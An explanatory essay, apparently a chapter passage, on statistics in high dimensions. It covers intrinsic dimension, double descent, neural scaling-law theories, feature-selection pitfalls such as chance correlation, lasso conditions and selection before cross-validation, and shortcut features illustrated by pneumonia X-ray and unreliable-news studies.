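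The intrinsic dimension k can replace d in Stone's rate. Samory Kpotufe proved in 2011 that averaging over nearest neighbours achieves the resulting rate for functions with s = 1, without needing k as an input. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) observes that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on data with many features, although they would do no better than guessing if distances fully concentrated. Kpotufe's result helps explain this.

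Hubness also follows intrinsic dimension. Across the 50 data sets, its rank correlation was 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of features. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled each feature's values separately among the examples, which keeps each feature's distribution but destroys the dependence between features. Hubness rose in most of the high-dimensional sets, so dependence between features makes data easier to handle. On one encoding of the digits, the skewness rose from 1.3 to 8.7.

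For text, low intrinsic dimension is at most part of the explanation. The estimate for the movie reviews is 55, far below 11,885, but with s = 1, a tenfold smaller error would still require 10^28 times as much data. The estimate for the newsgroup posts is 3,226, which is more than the number of posts, so it isn't very reliable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) raises the more basic objection that theories of this kind assume the data lie on a smooth surface, which sequences of separate tokens don't obviously do.

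### Functions made of smaller functions

A function of many inputs may be built from functions of a few inputs each. For example, a function of eight inputs might combine them in pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that suitably built deep networks can learn such functions at a rate that depends on the number of inputs to each step rather than the total. If each step has one derivative, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data, compared with 100,000 times as much for an arbitrary function of eight inputs with s = 1.

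Language has a similar hierarchy: words form phrases, and phrases form sentences. Researchers study it with toy grammars such as the random hierarchy model, published in 2024. The model rewrites a label as a pair of symbols, then rewrites each symbol as another pair, and so on, with several interchangeable pairs for each symbol. With 10 labels, 8 interchangeable pairs and 4 rounds of rewriting, every label produces strings of 16 symbols, with about 350 trillion possible strings across all labels. Deep networks need on the order of 10 × 8⁴ examples, or about 41,000.

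Networks can learn from so few examples because interchangeable pairs of symbols have the same correlation with the label. A network that detects these correlations can treat the pairs as synonyms, replace each pair with a single symbol, and repeat the process one level up. The method fails without these correlations. For example, if a label depended only on whether the number of certain symbols was odd or even, no small group of symbols would help predict it.

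The architecture matters too. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, shallow networks cannot learn even toy grammars of this kind efficiently, and neither can kernel methods, which compare examples using a fixed measure of similarity.

### Fitting noise without ruining predictions

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, including wrongly labelled ones. According to the traditional account, fitting wrong labels should ruin their predictions, and it does make some methods less accurate. For example, if 10% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random, the nearest-neighbour rule copies the flipped ones. Even with unlimited data, its predictions disagree with new labels 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, while the lowest possible rate is 10%.

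Linear models show when the damage is smaller. Take n examples with p independent, normally distributed features of equal size, and labels that contain noise of variance σ². If p is below n, least squares finds one best set of weights. If p is above n, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. The noise in the labels then adds to the expected squared error on new examples:

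- σ² × p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1
- σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1

With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² for 50 features and 10σ² for 90. It is infinite at 100 features, because only one set of weights then fits the noise exactly, and those weights may be enormous. With more features the error falls, to 11σ² at 110, σ² at 200 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

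The same formulas imply that more data can make predictions worse. With 100 features, going from 50 examples to 90 raises the error due to noise from about σ² to 10σ². The error peaks mainly because nothing limits the size of the weights. A suitable penalty on large weights largely removes the peak by stopping the model from fitting the noise exactly.

A model can predict badly even when noise causes little error. In this example, with 1,000 equally strong features, the model also misses 90% of the signal on average, because 100 examples determine the weights in only a tenth of the possible directions. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost optimally, which they call benign overfitting. Most of the signal must lie in strong features that number far fewer than n. There must also be far more than n weak features,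 with roughly similar strengths and a combined variance that is small compared with n times the variance of a strong feature.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 100 strong features with variance 1, and 10 million weak features with variance one millionth. The weak features have a combined variance of 10. Two things follow:

- The model can fit each example's noise with tiny weights on millions of weak features. A new example has a different combination of weak features, so these contributions nearly cancel. They add only about 10,000/10,000,000 = 0.1% of σ² to the error.
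- The weak features act like a penalty on the strong weights, but a mild one, which shrinks them by about 10/10,000 = 0.1%. Estimating the 100 strong weights adds another 100/10,000 = 1% of σ².

High dimension makes this possible because it takes a great many weak features to absorb the noise harmlessly. If the signal lay in the weak features, the same model would miss nearly all of it.

This theory applies more directly to classifiers trained with many passes over a small data set than to the initial training of language models. A language model trained with 20 tokens per parameter typically processes most of its text once and never fits it exactly, so its success needs another explanation.

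### Larger models need less text

A neural scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as its parameter count or its training data grow. Using data from the Chinchilla experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with M parameters and P training tokens, in nats per token, as

1.8172 + 477.82/M^0.3473 + 2,143.62/P^0.3672

The first term is the irreducible loss, which remains because the next token is partly unpredictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the amount of data grows. By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 340 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.3, while a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 26 billion, roughly a thirteenth as many.

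The union bound requires more data for every extra parameter, and so do the compression bounds described earlier if the extra parameters make the compressed model longer. In practice, extra parameters can reduce the amount of data needed. How much they reduce it is uncertain, because Barkeshli and colleagues found that this formula fits the measurements worse than more flexible methods. If a model sees each text once, needing less data means needing fewer training steps, so they suggest that larger models may need less data because good solutions become easier to reach.

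### Deriving a scaling law from text

The exponent on P determines how much a developer gains from more data. Researchers usually find it by training many models and fitting a curve, but Cagnetta and colleagues predict it from two properties of the text.

The first is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the lowest possible loss for predicting the next token from the previous n tokens. It falls as n grows, towards some limit H∞. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining gap shrinks as a power of n:

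Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The second is how quickly the dependence between tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens μ and ν, take the probability that ν occurs n places after μ and subtract the probability expected if the two were independent. This gives a table with one row and one column per token in the list. Its largest singular value, a standard measure of the strongest pattern in a table, is the strength of the dependence at distance n. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it also falls as a power:

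strength at distance n ∝ n^(−β)

A model has to estimate these dependencies from P training tokens, and the estimates contain random error proportional to 1/√P. It can detect the dependence at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that error, up to a constant. The amount of text this requires is proportional to n^(2β), so P tokens make dependencies visible up to a distance, or horizon, of

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

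Suppose that a model quickly learns to use everything within this horizon and can use nothing beyond it. Its loss is then about the lowest possible loss for a context of n* tokens. Putting n* into the first formula gives

loss − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

More text therefore helps mainly by letting the model use a longer context. With β = 0.88, the value for one of the collections below, using a context ten times as long requires about 58 (10^1.76) times as much text. For a program that counted sequences, the amount of text required would grow exponentially with context length.

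Dependence between examples reduced the effective sample size in the shop's reviews, but here dependence between words is what the model learns from. If all words were independent, every entry in the table would be zero, and a model could learn only how common each word is.

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the random error for pairs of tokens sampled independently. Pairs from the same document depend on each other, so the real error is probably larger. If this reduces the effective sample size by a constant factor, every dependence between tokens becomes harder to detect, but the exponent stays the same.

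### How well the predictions match

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on TinyStories (simple children's stories written by OpenAI's models) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles). They obtained β by counting pairs of tokens. They couldn't get Hₙ by counting, because most long contexts never recur, so they estimated it from the losses of models trained on the largest amounts of text. As the amount of training text grew, the losses approached a curve that was similar for several kinds of model.

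They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of text, most of them with about 98 million parameters and the largest with 600 million, and measured how quickly the loss fell:

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the value of longer contexts | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, from the fading of dependence | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
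| Measured exponent, five smallest amounts of text (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, eight smallest amounts (95% interval) | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The match is good, though the measured exponent for TinyStories falls as the fit includes larger amounts of text. When the fit includes twelve amounts, the exponent is between 0.149 and 0.175, which only just overlaps with the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a slowdown like this once the horizon approaches the longest context a model accepts.

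At an exponent of 0.185, ten times as much text removes about 35% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes roughly 42 times as much text. At 0.141, the figures are about 28% and 136 times. These experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so a context of 128 tokens has about a million features if each position gets one feature per token in the vocabulary. The gains are slow, but far faster than the worst case for that many features. In Stone's formula with s = 1, an exponent of 0.185 corresponds to about 9 dimensions. The comparison is loose, since Stone's theorem concerns smooth functions and squared error, but it gives an idea of how much the structure of text helps.

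A second test compares the loss curves for different context lengths n. According to the theory, these curves should have the same shape once the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. On both collections, the rescaled curves nearly coincided. In a third test, the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories approached its limit faster than the overall scaling law, which supports the assumption that models quickly learn what is within the horizon.

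Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The theory has no parameters fitted to the scaling curves it predicts, but γ comes from trained models. For WikiText-103, the central value of γ rests on three context lengths, because only the shortest contexts had clearly reached their limits. The dependence in WikiText-103 also fades at two speeds, and β describes only the first 32 tokens. For one Llama-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, which would imply an exponent of about 0.25, but the model's actual scaling still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

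The larger uncertainty is whether the two power laws, and the assumption of fast learning within the horizon, hold at the scale of current models, which nobody has tested. Even with all the available text, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The exponent also may not limit every method, since on toy grammars, networks that apply the same operation at every position can learn faster than the theory predicts.

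### Scaling without power laws in the data

Cagnetta and colleagues trace the power law in the loss to power laws in the text, but Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. They linked 8,192 points at random, each to about 13 others, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to one of its neighbours. In these sequences, all points occur about equally often, and the dependence between two points fades exponentially with the number of steps between them. When small transformers learned to predict the next point, their loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an average exponent of 0.75. The squared error of a power-law fit to the loss curves was about 1/24 that of an exponential fit.

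The two results can both be right. Cagnetta and colleagues divide the excess loss into a part due to the limited horizon and a part due to imperfect use of the information within it. In a random walk, only the current point affects the next one, so a longer horizon doesn't help and all the excess loss is of the second kind. The model has to learn a large table of probabilities, and simple counting would reduce that error in proportion to 1/P. Very different kinds of learning therefore produce a power law in the loss, so a power law is weak evidence for any one mechanism. The case for the horizon theory rests on the values of the exponents and on how well the rescaled curves line up.

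The exponents also depend on how researchers fit them. Barkeshli and colleagues found data exponents of about 0.36 to 0.51 for small transformers trained on educational web pages, two to three times those of Cagnetta and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from how the fits treat the irreducible loss, the constant that remains however much the data grow. If a loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 when the data grow tenfold, a power law without this constant gives an exponent of 0.08. If the constant is 1.5, the rest of the loss falls from 1.5 to 1.0, and the exponent is 0.18.

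Cagnetta and colleagues include the constant H∞ in their theory, but they describe fitting both γ and the measured exponents as straight lines on logarithmic scales, without it. Leaving it out could make both the predicted and the measured exponent too small, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

The two groups also differ on how much the exponent depends on the data. In the horizon theory, it should change with the statistics of the text. But when Barkeshli and colleagues simplified language step by step, down to sequences that reproduce only how often one token follows another, the data exponent stayed near 0.5. They trained only small models with contexts of 50 to 100 tokens, and their exponents varied with the range of data included in the fit. Researchers could test the two accounts against each other by measuring both properties of the text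 and the scaling curves on more collections, with the irreducible loss included each time.

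## Choosing features when there are more features than examples

A language model trained on trillions of tokens can learn which patterns in text are useful, but a shop with 10,000 reviews and 30,000 different words has much less data to learn from. The traditional remedy is feature selection, which keeps some features and discards the rest. Restricting the shop's classifier to 100 words gave it a non-vacuous guarantee, at least for independent reviews. But selection can go wrong in several ways. Much of the theory comes from the statistician Jianqing Fan and several groups of co-authors.

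### Noise accumulation

Some classifiers assign a new example to the class whose average example is closer. These averages come from a finite sample, so every feature adds a small error. Useless features add error but no signal, and the combined error from thousands of them can outweigh the signal from a few good features, a problem statisticians call noise accumulation.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, worked out how much harm it does. Suppose there are N training examples per class and m independent features, each with variance 1. Let D² be the sum of the squared differences between the two class means. The error rate is then about

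Φ( −D² / (2√(D² + 2m/N)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Useless features leave D² unchanged but raise 2m/N, the total error in the estimated difference between the classes.

Fan and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulation of 100 examples per class and 1,000 features. The class means differed by 3 standard deviations in the first 10 features and were equal in all the others. The researchers plotted the examples along the two directions in which they varied most. The classes separated well when the plot used the first 2 or 40 features, but poorly when it used 200 or all 1,000.

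The poor separation seems to be a mistake. Elman, Minnier and colleagues (2020), in *Noise Accumulation in High Dimensional Classification and Total Signal Index*, repeated the simulation with the same values and found clear separation even with 5,000 features. The formula agrees with them, since D² is 90 and the predicted error at 5,000 features is below 0.1%. Noise accumulation does become serious when the signal is weaker. The table gives the formula's error rates for class means that differ by 3 and by 1 in the ten informative features:

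| Features used | Informative features among them | Error, difference of 3 | Error, difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7% | 24% |
| 10 | 10 | below 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 40 | 10 | below 0.1% | 6.4% |
| 200 | 10 | below 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | below 0.1% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 10 | below 0.1% | 32% |

Elman and colleagues also trained three common classifiers on the weaker signal. With 5,000 features, a support vector machine, which weighs all features together, had a median error of 35%. Random forests had 19.5% and boosted trees 10%. Both combine many decision trees, and each tree selects features as it is built, which probably explains their lower error. The researchers mostly used default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

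Weakly informative features can also make a classifier worse. Fan and Lv (2009) point out in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* that such features can add more noise than signal. If we add 100 features whose class means differ by 0.1 to the example with ten features and a difference of 1, the error given by the formula rises from 5.9% to 6.5%, even though every added feature carries information.

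### Chance correlation

With enough features, some that are unrelated to the label will correlate with it by chance. The obvious method, choosing the features that correlate most strongly with the label, can therefore select useless ones.

In a second simulation, Fan and colleagues generated 60 examples with either 800 or 6,400 unrelated features. They recorded the largest correlation between the first feature and any other, and repeated this 1,000 times. The largest correlation grew with the number of features. For normally distributed features, its median should be about 0.42 with 800 features and 0.48 with 6,400.

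A simple approximation shows where such values come from. In n independent examples, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that it exceeds x standard deviations in either direction is very roughly e^(−x²/2). Among p features, we therefore expect about one to exceed x when p × e^(−x²/2) = 1, which gives

largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

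For the two simulations this gives 0.47 and 0.54, both somewhat too high, mainly because e^(−x²/2) overstates the chance of a large correlation. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a more accurate version that replaces 2 ln p with 2 ln p − ln ln p.

The largest chance correlation between a single feature and the outcome grows slowly as features are added, because it depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. Combinations of features can produce much larger chance correlations. For example, suppose there are 60 examples and 6,400 features unrelated to the outcome. Selecting the feature that best predicts the outcome, then adding three more, each chosen to best explain what is left, gives a combination whose correlation with the outcome is about 0.8.

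Fan, Shao and Zhou describe a real dataset with 47,292 measurements of gene activity for each of 90 people. A selection method chose 25 of the measurements to predict the activity of one further gene, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Even if all 47,292 features were unrelated to that gene, the best one would explain about 19% of the variance in a sample of 90. Repeating the search 25 times, each time on the variance left unexplained, would bring the correlation above 0.99. The fit is therefore no evidence by itself that the 25 measurements are related to the gene.

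For the shop's 30,000 words and 10,000 reviews, the approximation gives a largest chance correlation of √(20.6/10,000) ≈ 0.045 if the reviews are independent. Clustering by writer raises it. For example, the use of a word might have a correlation of 0.2 between two reviews by the same person, and the label a correlation of 0.5. We measure the correlation between a word and the label by standardizing both, multiplying them for each review and averaging the products. If the word and the label are unrelated, two products from the same writer have a correlation of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With 50 reviews per writer, that gives the design effect of 5.9 from the earlier example, and the largest chance correlation rises to about 0.11. If either the word or the label varied independently from review to review, the correlation between products would be zero and clustering would not raise the largest chance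 correlation.

The approximation fails for rare words. Suppose 10% of the shop's 10,000 reviews are unhappy and a word occurs in only three reviews. The chance that all three are unhappy is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and if they are, the word's correlation with unhappiness is 0.052. Under the normal distribution used in the approximation, the chance of a correlation that large is about one in five million. If 3,000 words occur in exactly three reviews each, about three of them will reach 0.052 by luck. Fan, Shao and Zhou note that the theory requires extreme values to be very unlikely. On a standard scale, the value for a word found in three of the 10,000 reviews is about 58 in those three and close to zero in the rest.

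### Incidental endogeneity

More data shrinks chance correlations, but a useless feature can also have a real correlation with the label. Selection methods usually split the label into a part the true features explain and a remainder, and assume the remainder is uncorrelated with every feature. Incidental endogeneity means some of the many collected features correlate with the remainder anyway. For example, if late deliveries make customers unhappy and parcels are often late in December, "Christmas" will correlate with unhappiness even if the product is fine.

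In *Endogeneity in high dimensions*, Fan and Liao (2012) proved that a broad class of selection methods cannot reliably recover the true features, however large the sample, when useless features are correlated with the remainder, the part of the label that the true features don't explain. In their simulation with 200 examples, 5 of 50 features affected the label. With a small penalty on extra features, the method selected all 5, plus an average of 38 of the other 45. With the largest penalty, it selected an average of only 2.6 useless features but missed 1.4 of the true ones. This design was extreme because all 45 useless features were built to contain the remainder. Fan and Liao's alternative method made almost no mistakes. It assumes that some observed variables are unrelated to the remainder, but these can be the true features themselves, and the user doesn't need to know in advance which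 they are.

Fan and colleagues looked for the problem in 148 tissue samples from prostate cancer patients. They predicted the activity of DDR1, a gene linked to the disease, from 12,718 other genes, and their method selected 37. The part of DDR1's activity that these 37 genes didn't explain still correlated with many of the other genes. These correlations were stronger than those the researchers found after shuffling the samples to break any real connection, so chance alone doesn't explain them.

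They call this stark evidence of endogeneity, but it may have other causes. The method may have missed some genes that predict DDR1, and their effect would then show up in the remainder. The samples also came from public archives, and differences between laboratories can shift thousands of measurements at once. In either case, the assumption that the remainder is unrelated to the other features fails for the model they fitted. Real correlations of this kind may also disappear in data from another source.

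### The lasso

The method that selected the 37 genes was the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. It chooses the weights β of a linear model by minimizing

(1/2n) × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The second term is a penalty, and λ sets its strength. If the features are uncorrelated and on a standard scale, the lasso takes the weight that least squares would give each feature and moves it towards zero by λ. If that weight was already within λ of zero, the lasso sets it to exactly zero, which removes the feature from the model.

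The lasso keeps out useless features only if its penalty λ exceeds their largest chance correlation with the noise. A penalty that large also removes true features with weights below that level.

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out when the lasso finds exactly the right features. Besides independent examples and noise unrelated to the features, his theorem requires that:

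- the true features are not close to being combinations of one another;
- no useless feature can be predicted too well from the true ones;
- the true weights are large compared with λ.

For p independent, normally distributed features, of which s have nonzero weights, the number of examples needed is about

n = 2s ln(p − s) + s + 1

In large problems, the lasso almost always succeeds above this threshold and almost always fails below it. For 100 true words among 30,000, the first term is about 2,060 and the total is about 2,160 examples. For 100 true words among 300,000, the total is only about 2,620. Adding many irrelevant features therefore requires few extra examples, if few features matter and the conditions hold.

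Word counts are mostly zeros, but that need not be a problem. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) proves that the same threshold holds for certain random data in which nearly all entries are zero. However, those data don't have the huge differences in frequency that words do.

### Why reviews break the conditions

Words with related meanings or uses violate the second condition. Suppose "excellent" and "recommend" affect the label and "stars" doesn't, but reviewers often use "stars" with the other two. Suppose also that, with all three on a standard scale, the best prediction of "stars" is 0.6 times "excellent" plus 0.6 times "recommend". One unit of weight on "stars" can then replace 0.6 units on each of the other words. This adds a penalty of 1 but removes a penalty of 1.2, so the lasso selects "stars" even with unlimited data. The condition rules this out by requiring that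 such weights add up to less than 1 in absolute value.

Near-synonyms cause a different problem. If "excellent" and "superb" had identical counts, the lasso objective would be the same whether the weight went to one word or was split between them. If their counts are merely similar, small chance differences in the sample determine which word is selected. A new sample can therefore change the list of selected words while hardly changing the predictions.

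Clustered reviews also carry less information than the threshold assumes. For example, one habitually dissatisfied customer who signs all fifty of their reviews "cheers" links that word with dissatisfaction fifty times. If the unexplained part of the label clusters by writer as strongly as the labels did above, the 10,000 reviews count as roughly 1,700 independent ones, fewer than the 2,160 required. This comparison is rough because Wainwright's theorem doesn't cover clustered data.

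### How much the selected features vary

Feature selection can be very unstable. Two well-known lists of genes meant to predict the course of breast cancer, one of 70 genes and one of 76, had only three genes in common. Ein-Dor and colleagues reanalysed the data behind the 70-gene list in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (2005). They found that the genes selected depended heavily on which patients they used, and that many other lists predicted about equally well. Many genes correlated with survival, the differences between their correlations were small, and the correlations varied strongly between groups of patients. In 2006, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated that two studies would need several thousand patients each for their lists to overlap by half.

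A model that uses an unstable list of features can still predict well, so how much the instability matters depends on the purpose. The shop can use any of several lists to sort reviews, but the presence of "lid" and absence of "handle" on one list isn't enough reason to redesign a kettle.

One check is to select features separately on two random halves of the data and keep only those chosen both times, as Fan and Lv describe. If each half contributes 100 useless words at random from 30,000, only about a third of a word will be in both lists on average. Meinshausen and Bühlmann extended the idea in *Stability Selection* (2010) by drawing many random halves and keeping the features chosen in at least a share π of them. If each run selects q features on average, the expected number of useless ones kept is at most

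q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

With q = 100, π = 0.9 and p = 30,000, the limit is 0.42. The theorem assumes that all useless features are equally likely to be selected, which is doubtful when some words are common and others rare. The method can also discard good features. If "excellent" and "superb" are each selected in half of the runs, neither reaches the 90% threshold, so both are discarded.

Random halves of the shop's reviews would also both contain reviews by the same 200 writers, so the customer who writes "cheers" could cause that word to be selected in both. Keeping each writer's reviews in the same half avoids this.

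### Selection in text classifiers

In the 1990s, most text classifiers used word counts, and developers routinely cut the vocabulary before training. Two common scores for ranking words were chi-squared and information gain. Chi-squared measures how far a word's counts in each class depart from what independence would predict. When there are two classes and we record only whether a word occurs, it equals n × r², where r is the word's correlation with the label. Among 30,000 words unrelated to the label, the largest value would be about 18 by the more accurate formula above. About 1,500 of these words would exceed 3.84, the usual cutoff for a single test at the 5% level.

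Information gain measures how much learning whether a word occurs reduces uncertainty about the label. If half of the reviews come from unhappy customers, and "returned" occurs in 30% of unhappy reviews and 5% of happy ones, the gain is 0.085 bits out of a possible 1.

Yang and Pedersen compared five scores in *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (1997), and information gain and chi-squared worked best. On Reuters news stories, removing up to 98% of the words made a nearest-neighbour classifier slightly more accurate. But in *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (1998), Joachims found that a classifier using only the words with the lowest information gain still did much better than chance. Text seems to have many slightly informative words rather than a few informative ones among many useless ones. Discarding words therefore loses information, and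 a method that controls its weights well may do better with all of them.

Learned representations have largely replaced this step. A language model gives "excellent" and "superb" similar vectors, so researchers don't have to choose between them. But entries in those vectors can still correlate with a property by chance. If a researcher searches 5,120 entries for one that tracks some property of 200 labelled texts, the best unrelated entry will have a correlation of up to about 0.29. Endogeneity also remains a problem, because the vector may also encode the month or the writer.

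### Selecting features before cross-validation

Cross-validation is a common way to estimate a model's error without a separate test set. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. The estimate is badly wrong if someone has already used all the data to choose the features.

Selecting features using all the examples before cross-validating can make the estimated error far too low. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They simulated 50 examples in two equal classes, with 5,000 features unrelated to the class, so any classifier would have an expected error of 50%. They picked the 100 features that correlated most strongly with the labels across all 50 examples, then cross-validated a nearest-neighbour classifier on those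 features. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated error was 3%.

A rough calculation shows that such a low figure is plausible. In a sample of 50 examples, the best 100 of 5,000 features unrelated to the label (the top 2%) all have correlations with it above about 0.33 in absolute value. If each feature has variance 1, the squared distance between two examples then averages about 170 within a class and 230 between classes, so an example's nearest neighbour is nearly always in its own class. This also holds for the examples in the test part, because their labels helped to choose the features, but it would not hold for new examples.

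A larger sample reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose the shop had 10,000 independent reviews, half of them unhappy, and 30,000 words, all unrelated to the label. If it picked the best 100 words before cross-validating a linear classifier, the estimated error rate would be about 37% instead of the true 50%, assuming the words behaved like normally distributed features.

The remedy is to select the features again in each round of cross-validation, using only the nine training parts. In the textbook's example, the estimate then returns to about 50%. Steps that ignore the labels, such as dropping every word that occurs in fewer than five reviews, can safely come before cross-validation.

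## Features that predict in one source and fail in another

Repeating the selection in every round guards against chance correlations, but not against shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that really does predict the label in the sampled sources, but not in others. Data with many sources and many features are likely to contain shortcuts, because with enough features, some will reveal which source an example came from, and sources often differ in how common each label is.

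### How a mark of the source becomes a predictor

Suppose the shop pools 10,000 reviews from its website, where 90% of customers are satisfied, with 10,000 from its phone app, where 40% are. The word "verified" occurs in 80% of the website's reviews and 5% of the app's. Within each source, the word is unrelated to satisfaction. But in the pooled data, 87% of reviews with the word come from satisfied customers, compared with 49% of those without it.

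For two sources of equal size, the covariance between the word and the label is

¼ × (difference in the word's frequency) × (difference in the share of satisfied customers)

Here that is ¼ × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.094, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.40. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that any such correlation requires a factor that carries information about both the features and the label. In this example, the factor is the source.

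More data shrinks chance correlations. Among 30,000 unrelated words, the largest chance correlation would be about 0.03 in 20,000 independent reviews and 0.003 in two million. The correlation for "verified" would stay at 0.40, and the larger sample would only make the estimate more precise.

High dimension makes the problem worse because many features that each differ only slightly between sources can together identify the source. Suppose 1,000 independent, normally distributed features each differ in mean between two sources by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best guess of the source is wrong 48% of the time with one feature, but less than 6% of the time with all 1,000.

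### A word that reverses

A shortcut can also arise when all sources have the same share of satisfied customers. Imagine three review sites with 1,000 reviews each, half of them from satisfied customers. On two of the sites "cheap" is usually praise, and on the third it is usually a complaint. The last two columns show how often a rule is right if it predicts "satisfied" whenever the word occurs and "not satisfied" otherwise:

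| Site | "Cheap" in satisfied reviews | "Cheap" in other reviews | Accuracy of "cheap" | Accuracy of "recommend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount groceries | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% | 75% |
| Second-hand furniture | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 75% |
| Luxury watches | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 10% | 75% |

A model trained on the first two sites will rely on "cheap", which is right 85% of the time there. Adding "recommend" doesn't improve accuracy if the two words are independent among reviews with the same label, because "cheap" is then right almost twice as often as "recommend" when they disagree. The best model for the two training sites therefore uses "cheap" alone, and it classifies only 10% of the watch reviews correctly.

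### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 X-rays, 1.2% of them with pneumonia. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396, 34.2% with pneumonia, and a network in Indiana supplied 3,807, 1.0% with pneumonia. The researchers used the Indiana X-rays only to test the pneumonia models.

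A neural network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

Much of the higher score comes from the difference between the hospitals. A rule that ignores the images and ranks all Mount Sinai patients above all NIH patients scores 0.861 on the same mixed test set. Another network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

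These figures don't prove that pooling harmed the pneumonia network. Tested on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals it was trained on. Networks trained on only one hospital scored lower in Indiana than the pooled network, at 0.756 and 0.725. The mixed test set was mainly misleading about how well the network could recognize pneumonia.

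A second experiment gives better evidence of harm. Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied the pneumonia rates, keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
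| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the training hospitals. On the Indiana data, all four networks trained with unequal pneumonia rates across hospitals scored below the one trained with equal rates. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% intervals extend about 0.09 either way.

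### Unreliable news and the website

Text can reveal its source just as clearly. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examines programs that judge whether an article is reliable from the article alone. In the data used, every article has the label of the site that published it, so an accurate report in the Daily Mail counts as unreliable.

RoBERTa, a language model released by Facebook in 2019, was trained on headlines and articles with equal numbers of each label. When the articles were divided at random, its accuracy on the test articles was 96.9%. When the test articles came from sites absent from the training data, its average accuracy over five divisions fell to 80.4%, with a range from below 60% to above 90%. Accuracy was higher on sites that resembled training sites with the same label.

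Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that they no longer indicated reliability, and again split the articles at random. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%, which it could do only by learning which site each article came from and remembering that site's label. Recognizing sites is therefore enough to score close to the original 96.9%. But the original model's 80.4% on unfamiliar sites suggests that it had also learned something that applies to other sites.

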